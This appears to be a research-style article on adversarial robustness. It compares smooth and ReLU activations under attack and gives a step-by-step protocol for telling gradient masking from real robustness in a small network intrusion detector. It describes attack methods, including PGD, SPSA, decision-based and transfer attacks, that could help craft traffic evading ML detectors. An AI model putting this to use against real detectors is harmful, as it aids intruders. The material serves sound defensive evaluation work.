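With c = g = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when ν is tiny, 0.62 when ν = 2 and 0.36 when ν = 10. In a network with one hidden layer, ν depends directly on the activation's second derivative, so a less curved activation should keep the boundary further away, other things being equal.

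Changing the activation also changes c and g, so other things are not equal. Singla and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the function z · σ(βz), which has curvature β/2. It is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. The figures below are accuracies under attack at the end of training.

| β | Curvature | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
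| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Low curvature closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Test accuracy rose with curvature over this whole range.

The benefit of low curvature appears when training runs too long. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images late in training, while still improving on the training images. On CIFAR-100, ReLU and SiLU had nearly the same robust accuracy at their best checkpoints (25.9% and 25.8%), but by the end of training ReLU had fallen to 18.8% and SiLU only to 24.3%. Stopping at the right time therefore removed SiLU's advantage. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs also nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, despite its kink.

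These tests used 20-step PGD with five restarts, which is too weak to reliably distinguish networks whose accuracies differ by one percentage point. Gowal and colleagues report that one adversarially trained network had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under stronger attacks.

More recent work with AutoAttack suggests that the best curvature is moderate. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varied the steepness of softplus, SiLU and a third related function on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under attack peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10 with three methods of adversarial training. Each setting had only one training run, but neighbouring settings followed the same trend.

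The range agrees with results from other groups. When Dai and colleagues let the network learn the steepness, the learned curvatures were 4.7 and 5.5 for SiLU and 6.8 and 9.9 for softplus, depending on the network. At these curvatures, softplus is almost a ReLU. With a curvature of 6.8, its derivative is 0.06 at z = −0.1 and about a millionth at z = −0.5. The most robust smooth activations on CIFAR-10 therefore keep nearly all of ReLU's flat negative side and round off only the corner.

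This pattern does not hold on ImageNet, where SiLU with a curvature of 0.5 beat the steep softplus with a curvature of 2.5, and both beat ReLU. Dataset size may be part of the reason. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, adding six million synthetic images increased the advantage of all three learnable smooth functions over ReLU in both networks. The advantage of one of them, a shifted SiLU, grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points on ResNet-18.

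Their paper also says that this function beat ReLU by 2.28 points on WRN-28-10 without extra images, but its table shows the function scoring 0.48 points below ReLU.

### Weight decay and the length of training

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier comparisons had used training settings that favored some activations. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, they chose the best weight decay for each of ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU, then compared the four activations across networks of many sizes on three image datasets.

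With 100 passes through the training data, ReLU did best in most cases. With 400 passes on CIFAR-10, larger batches, and weights averaged over many training steps, the smooth functions did better than ReLU, and SiLU did best. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about their own set-ups.

The smooth functions also needed an exemption from weight decay for batch normalisation, which standardises each pre-activation and then multiplies it by a learned scale. Ordinary weight decay shrinks that scale along with the other weights. The likely reason why this hurts smooth functions more is that ReLU has no scale of its own. Halving its input halves its output, and the next layer can undo the change by doubling its weights. For softplus, however,

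(1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz)) = softplus(αz)/α

so multiplying the pre-activations by α has the same effect as making the function α times steeper, once the next layer has rescaled the output. The same identity holds for SiLU. Shrinking the learned scale therefore lowers the effective curvature and pushes the function towards the range where networks on CIFAR-10 struggle to learn.

So the best curvature depends on the network. The range of 4 to 10 applies to networks whose pre-activations have a typical spread, and a different weight decay could shift it.

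Training can also produce large differences between activations that are mathematically equivalent. Dai and colleagues tried a ReLU with a learnable slope on the positive side. Rescaling the weights turns any such network into an ordinary ReLU network with the same scores, yet the learnable version reached only 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on WRN-28-10, against 52.0% for ReLU. If optimisation alone can lower accuracy by seven points, a gap of one or two points between activations is weak evidence of a difference between the functions themselves.

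### Activations in the most robust networks

Networks using SiLU have set new records for robust accuracy. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined it with a much larger network, weight averaging and the TRADES method of adversarial training. Their network reached 57.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, or 65.9% with extra training images, improving on the previous best by 3.5 and 6.4 points. Most of that gain came from the other changes, since SiLU alone had added about one point. When they checked for gradient masking, the gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

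ReLU remained competitive. Huang and colleagues used it in the network they designed in 2022, which reached 61.1% robust accuracy without extra training images. ReLU's kink is evidently not a serious obstacle when the network is well designed and suitably trained.

Recent proposals for new activations vary in how well they were tested. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* recommends CELU for networks trained on strong PGD examples, but it bases its ranking on FGSM. Its method also adds random noise to the test images to disrupt attacks, which is a known way to mask gradients.

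Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, used AutoAttack. Their function is

(1/α) ln(1 + e^(−αz)) + z

which they present as new. But z equals (1/α) ln(e^(αz)), so the sum is (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz)), the same steep softplus that Xie and colleagues used in 2020. What they add is a clip that holds the input between two limits. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best version reached 51.96%, compared with 49.82% for ReLU.

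That version has α = 36, a curvature of 9, and limits of about ±1.85. Its derivative is exactly zero beyond those limits, so it blocks the gradient for large positive inputs, where ReLU would let it through. Yu and colleagues report no adaptive attack that substitutes another derivative in those flat regions. Such an attack on MeanSparse, which also has flat regions, lowered AutoAttack's figures by two to three points, about as much as the whole gain here. Yu and colleagues also picked the best of many values of α by its score under attack, which favours the new function, although ReLU's figure was also the best of three runs.

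The gain could still be real, since Dai and colleagues' learnable softplus had no clip and beat ReLU under AutoAttack on the same type of network, by 0.8 points, or 3.1 with extra images. Testing the 2025 function without its clip, or attacking it using a derivative of 1 outside the clip's limits, would show how much of the improvement comes from the rounded corner.

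## How can a tester tell masking from robustness when comparing activations?

A tester can fix the possible causes of a failed attack one at a time and see whether ReLU's advantage shrinks. If the advantage disappears once the attack has a usable gradient, it came from masking. If it remains after every fix, it is probably real, and for a network as small as the recommended intrusion detector, an exact solver can check this for each flow. The example here uses a detector of that kind, with 30 features and one hidden layer of 64 units, and tanh and ELU networks of the same shape.

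### Making the networks comparable

The ReLU, tanh and ELU networks need the same features, scaling, training flows, width and length of training. The tester should train each network from several random starting points, because a gap between activations is weak evidence that the activation matters if two ReLU networks differ just as much.

The networks' clean accuracy also has to match. elShehaby and Matrawy report clean accuracy by depth and feature count but not by activation, so readers can't check whether it matched. Two equally accurate networks can still misclassify different flows, so the comparison is fairest when the tester attacks only flows that every network classifies correctly. The tester should also report missed malicious flows separately from false alarms.

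Weight scale is harder to hold fixed because it affects the activations differently. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, which isn't generally true of tanh or ELU. It is better to try the same range of learning rates and weight decays for each activation, choose the settings with the best clean accuracy, and report the resulting logit margins.

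Each test includes the repairs from earlier tests, so the order matters. The tester should run every test on all three networks.

| Test | Result that points to masking | Result that points to a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Count zero gradients | Only the loss gradient is zero: softmax. The margin gradient is zero too: hidden units | Few zeros in any network |
| Attack the logit margin | Success on ReLU rises: softmax | Little change |
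| Substitute a derivative | Success rises mainly on ReLU: inactive units | Little change, or the same rise in all three |
| Add steps and restarts | The gap closes: the attack was too weak, or units needed several steps to switch | Success levels off and the gap remains |
| Remove the budget limit | Success stays below 100%: the attack is stuck | Success reaches 100%, at larger distances for ReLU |
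| Use scores or labels only | The attack breaks ReLU inputs that gradient attacks missed | Few or no new successes |
| Transfer examples | Examples from tanh or ELU break ReLU inputs that its own gradient missed | Few or no new successes |
| Verify the ReLU network exactly | Many surviving inputs have adversarial examples | Most surviving inputs have none |

The last three tests can reveal masking without identifying its cause.

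### Zero gradients and saturated outputs

The first test computes two gradients for every flow, one for the cross-entropy loss and one for the logit margin. If only the loss gradient is zero, the softmax has saturated. If both are zero, the hidden layer is blocking the gradient. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic helps show why, because most zeros caused by rounding in tanh or ELU disappear, while those from inactive ReLU units remain.

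As before, a zero from inactive units counts as masking only if some of them can switch on within the budget.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates a zero-gradient check as the first of six warning signs. The check raises an alarm if the gradient is zero, or impossible to compute, for any of ten inputs. Ten is too few here, because if 1% of flows have a zero gradient, a sample of ten will miss all of them about 90% of the time. The detector is small enough that a tester can check every flow in the test set, one class at a time.

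Next, the tester repeats the attack using the logit margin as the loss. Pintor and colleagues cut a distilled MNIST classifier's robust accuracy from 95% to 1% by attacking the logits. If the attack's success rate rose similarly against the ReLU detector but not against the other two, softmax saturation would explain the part of the gap that closed.

A logit-based loss is sometimes weaker than cross-entropy, though. On a classifier with an added detector for adversarial inputs, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 3% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 68% with a logit-based loss. The tester should run both and count a flow as broken if either attack succeeds.

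### Substituted derivatives, more steps and no budget

To test for inactive units, the tester can replace ReLU's derivative in the backward pass with either ELU's derivative or LinBP's constant derivative of 1. ELU's derivative gives more weight to inactive units that are close to switching on, but almost none to a unit whose pre-activation is −10. LinBP's derivative gives all inactive units the same weight as active ones.

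The tanh and ELU networks need the same treatment as a control, because a constant derivative can also help an attack on tanh by restoring the gradient through saturated units. If success rises by 20 points in all three networks, the substitute derivative gives the attack a better search direction in general, and inactive ReLU units do not explain the gap.

The attack also needs enough steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack more successful, and starting from at least ten random points. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and flag the attack if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in that loss.

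They also found a flaw in the PGD code of four popular libraries, including version 1.11.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that elShehaby and Matrawy used. The code returned the last point of the search even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. On a k-winners-take-all network, this hid successful attacks on 23% of images. elShehaby and Matrawy do not give their library version, so it is unclear whether the flaw affected their results. A tester can avoid the flaw by saving every adversarial example found during the search.

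With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should eventually succeed. If some flows never change label, the search is stuck. If all of them do, the tester can compare the distances at which they first change label. A larger typical distance for ReLU would suggest real robustness, although the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation that also works.

Published results for this check depend heavily on how the tester runs the attack. Pintor and colleagues tried unlimited attacks on ten images for each of six published defences, and some images survived for every defence. But in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, an unlimited PGD attack reduced three of the same defences to 0% accuracy. A tester whose attack fails therefore has reason to check its settings before blaming the activation.

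### Attacks that do not use the network's gradient

Score-based attacks estimate the slope from the network's outputs. One of them, SPSA, draws a random vector Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and compares the loss at two points on opposite sides of x:

g = Δ · (L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)) / 2α

It averages this estimate over many draws of Δ and then takes a step, as PGD does.

With ReLU, SPSA can miss the slope if the distance α is too small. In the earlier one-unit example, the unit switches on at x = 0.1. With α = 0.01, both points lie in the flat region and SPSA estimates a slope of zero, just as backpropagation does. With α = 0.2, one of the points switches the unit on and the estimate has the right sign. In the version with 100 features, even α = 0.3 switches the unit on in only about one draw in 1,100, so a few hundred draws would often miss it.

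*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of masking exposed by SPSA. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, and a random feature classifier approximates this with many random waves. The table shows robust accuracy for two such classifiers on different image datasets, one approximating a Gaussian kernel and the other a Laplacian kernel.

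| Budget | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.6% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 42.9% | 49.2% | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 6.9% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 8.6% |

PGD is the stronger attack on the Gaussian version, as expected when the gradient is useful. On the Laplacian version, it misses most of the adversarial examples. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the Laplacian version's waves, some of which have extremely high frequencies. The gradient at a point then mostly reflects tiny ripples, while SPSA compares points further apart. Because the masking here comes from a noisy gradient rather than a zero gradient, a count of zero gradients would probably not have detected it.

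A lack of new successes with SPSA is much weaker evidence, because SPSA can be a poor attack. At a budget of 40/255, a full Laplacian kernel machine kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 13.5% under PGD. SPSA would not have revealed the error if PGD had overestimated that model's robustness by 20 points.

Decision-based attacks avoid the problem of choosing α. To disguise a malicious flow, the attack can start from a real benign flow and move towards the malicious one while keeping the "benign" label. It doesn't need the slope at the malicious flow, so it doesn't matter if every unit is inactive there. These attacks often need more than 100,000 queries per input, but a 64-unit network can process them quickly.

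Average success rates can hide evidence of masking, because a decision-based attack might succeed less often overall than gradient attacks but still break flows that resisted all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare attacks input by input. They regard gradient-free attacks that outperform white-box ones as strong evidence of masking.

The tester can also check transfer by creating adversarial examples on the tanh and ELU networks and trying them on the ReLU network, and vice versa. To measure how well examples transfer when the activation is the same, the tester trains a second ReLU network from a different starting point. Examples transfer best when the source network misclassifies them with high confidence.

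In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) use a second, unmasked model to guide the search for adversarial examples on the target itself. They argue that ordinary transferred examples contain noise specific to the model that produced them. For the detectors, the ELU network could serve as the guide.

### Exact verification of the ReLU detector

After the attacks, the tester can run an exact solver on every flow that the ReLU network still classifies correctly. At most 64 units can switch, which should be few enough for the solver described earlier.

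The solver can establish a real advantage for ReLU even though no equivalent solver exists for tanh. Suppose the attacks break 25% of flows on the ReLU network and 60% on the tanh network, and the solver finds that 40% of flows have an adversarial example on the ReLU network. The attacks missed adversarial examples for 15% of the flows on the ReLU network, but it is still more robust on these flows by at least 20 percentage points, because at least 60% are vulnerable on the tanh network. If the solver had found 70% instead, we couldn't tell which network is more robust, because the true figure for tanh could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

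The solver's examples can also help explain why an attack failed. For each flow the attack missed, the tester can check which units are active at the adversarial example but inactive at the original flow. If the gradient pointed away from the example, and adding those units' terms back would have corrected its direction, the inactive units caused the attack to miss the example.

An exact result holds only for the flows and the budget tested. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof about one set of examples does not apply to a new set.

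### How far to trust the tests

The tester can check an attack by running it on a network with a known weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend building deliberately broken models for this purpose, and Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test follows the same principle.

For the ReLU detector, the tester could add one hidden unit with a weight of +1 or −1 on each of the 30 features. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can raise the unit's pre-activation by up to 15. If the bias sets the pre-activation to −12 at the chosen flow, the unit is inactive there, but an attacker can raise the pre-activation to +3. A large enough outgoing weight then guarantees that an adversarial example exists. A random start typically shifts the pre-activation by only about 1.6, so even hundreds of thousands of random points would almost certainly leave the unit inactive. An attack that cannot find this example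 is not a reliable test for masking by inactive units. To check for masking by the softmax, the tester could multiply all the logits by 1,000, which should not change the attack's success rate.

Some diagnostics need less computation and use only the path of the attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* recommends the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by FGSM and PGD, which is low when the gradient at the input is a poor guide for the attack. But an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.064 and a masked one 0.066, and PGD reduced the accuracy of both to zero. The score of an ordinarily trained detector is therefore hard to interpret without a reference network of the same architecture.

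Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded each step of PGD on small ReLU networks trained on pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves under attacks with a budget of 0.1, which is not surprising because their robust accuracies at that budget were 73.0% and 75.3%. At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%.

A gradient that changes direction sharply between attack steps is not enough to show that a network lacks robustness. Early in the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at the smaller budget and 0.20 in the one trained at the larger budget, yet the second network was more robust at both budgets. Durgule prefers to count the steps before the label changes, but the label may also never change in a masked network, so this count cannot separate masking from robustness.

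A network can pass several standard tests for masking and still be masked. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the Feature Scatter defence had 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, and an unlimited attack reduced its accuracy to zero. These results showed no clear sign of masking, but AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 39.0% at the same budget as PGD and SPSA.

Naseer and colleagues trace the problem in this defence to label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers. In their own experiment, they combined smoothing with single-step adversarial training and large random starting points. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from about 0% to about 75%, a rise they attribute to masking.

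Each test covers only the failures its designers thought of. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still exist even if none of their indicators is triggered. Only the exact solver rules out every attack within the budget, and there is no such check for the tanh and ELU networks.

### Changes that real traffic allows

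A max-norm budget ignores the constraints between traffic features. For example, the average packet size must lie between the smallest and largest packet sizes. A flow uses only one protocol, which elShehaby and Matrawy encode as a set of zeros and ones, but with ε = 0.5 an attacker could set two protocols to 0.5 each.

Such impossible inputs can distort the comparison. If most of the tanh network's adversarial examples break these rules and most of the ReLU network's do not, the ranking could reverse for real traffic. A proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget also covers every valid flow within it, but not valid flows outside it. An intruder who can add a lot of padding has no reason to keep the change small.

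Attacks for tabular data are designed to follow such rules. Yadav and colleagues used CaFA, which first learns from the data which combinations of values cannot occur together. It then uses a variant of PGD to perturb each feature according to its type, and finally uses a logic solver to turn the result back into a valid input. The search still depends on a gradient, so masking can weaken it too, and the tests above are still necessary.

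A comparison of activations should also use the same flows throughout and count a flow as safe from the attack if it yields no valid adversarial example. Yadav and colleagues instead report accuracy only on the inputs that satisfy the rules at each stage. On a bank marketing dataset, a neural network's accuracy appeared to rise under attack, from 87.8% to 90.3%, because the two figures cover different sets of inputs.

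Gradient problems also occur in attacks that produce working files. Pintor and colleagues re-examined an attack that modifies Windows programs without changing what they do. The malware detector still caught 26% of the modified programs. Using their indicators, they found a problem with the gradient through the detector's final sigmoid. They also found that for 12% of the programs, the attack had produced a successful version and then discarded it. Saving those versions would have lowered the detection rate to about 14%.

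For the small ReLU detector, the tester can add many of the traffic rules to the exact solver, which handles linear conditions and variables that must be 0 or 1. These rules can require the average packet size to lie between the minimum and the maximum, and exactly one protocol variable to equal 1. The tester can also add limits on what an intruder controls, such as allowing the number of bytes sent to rise but not fall.
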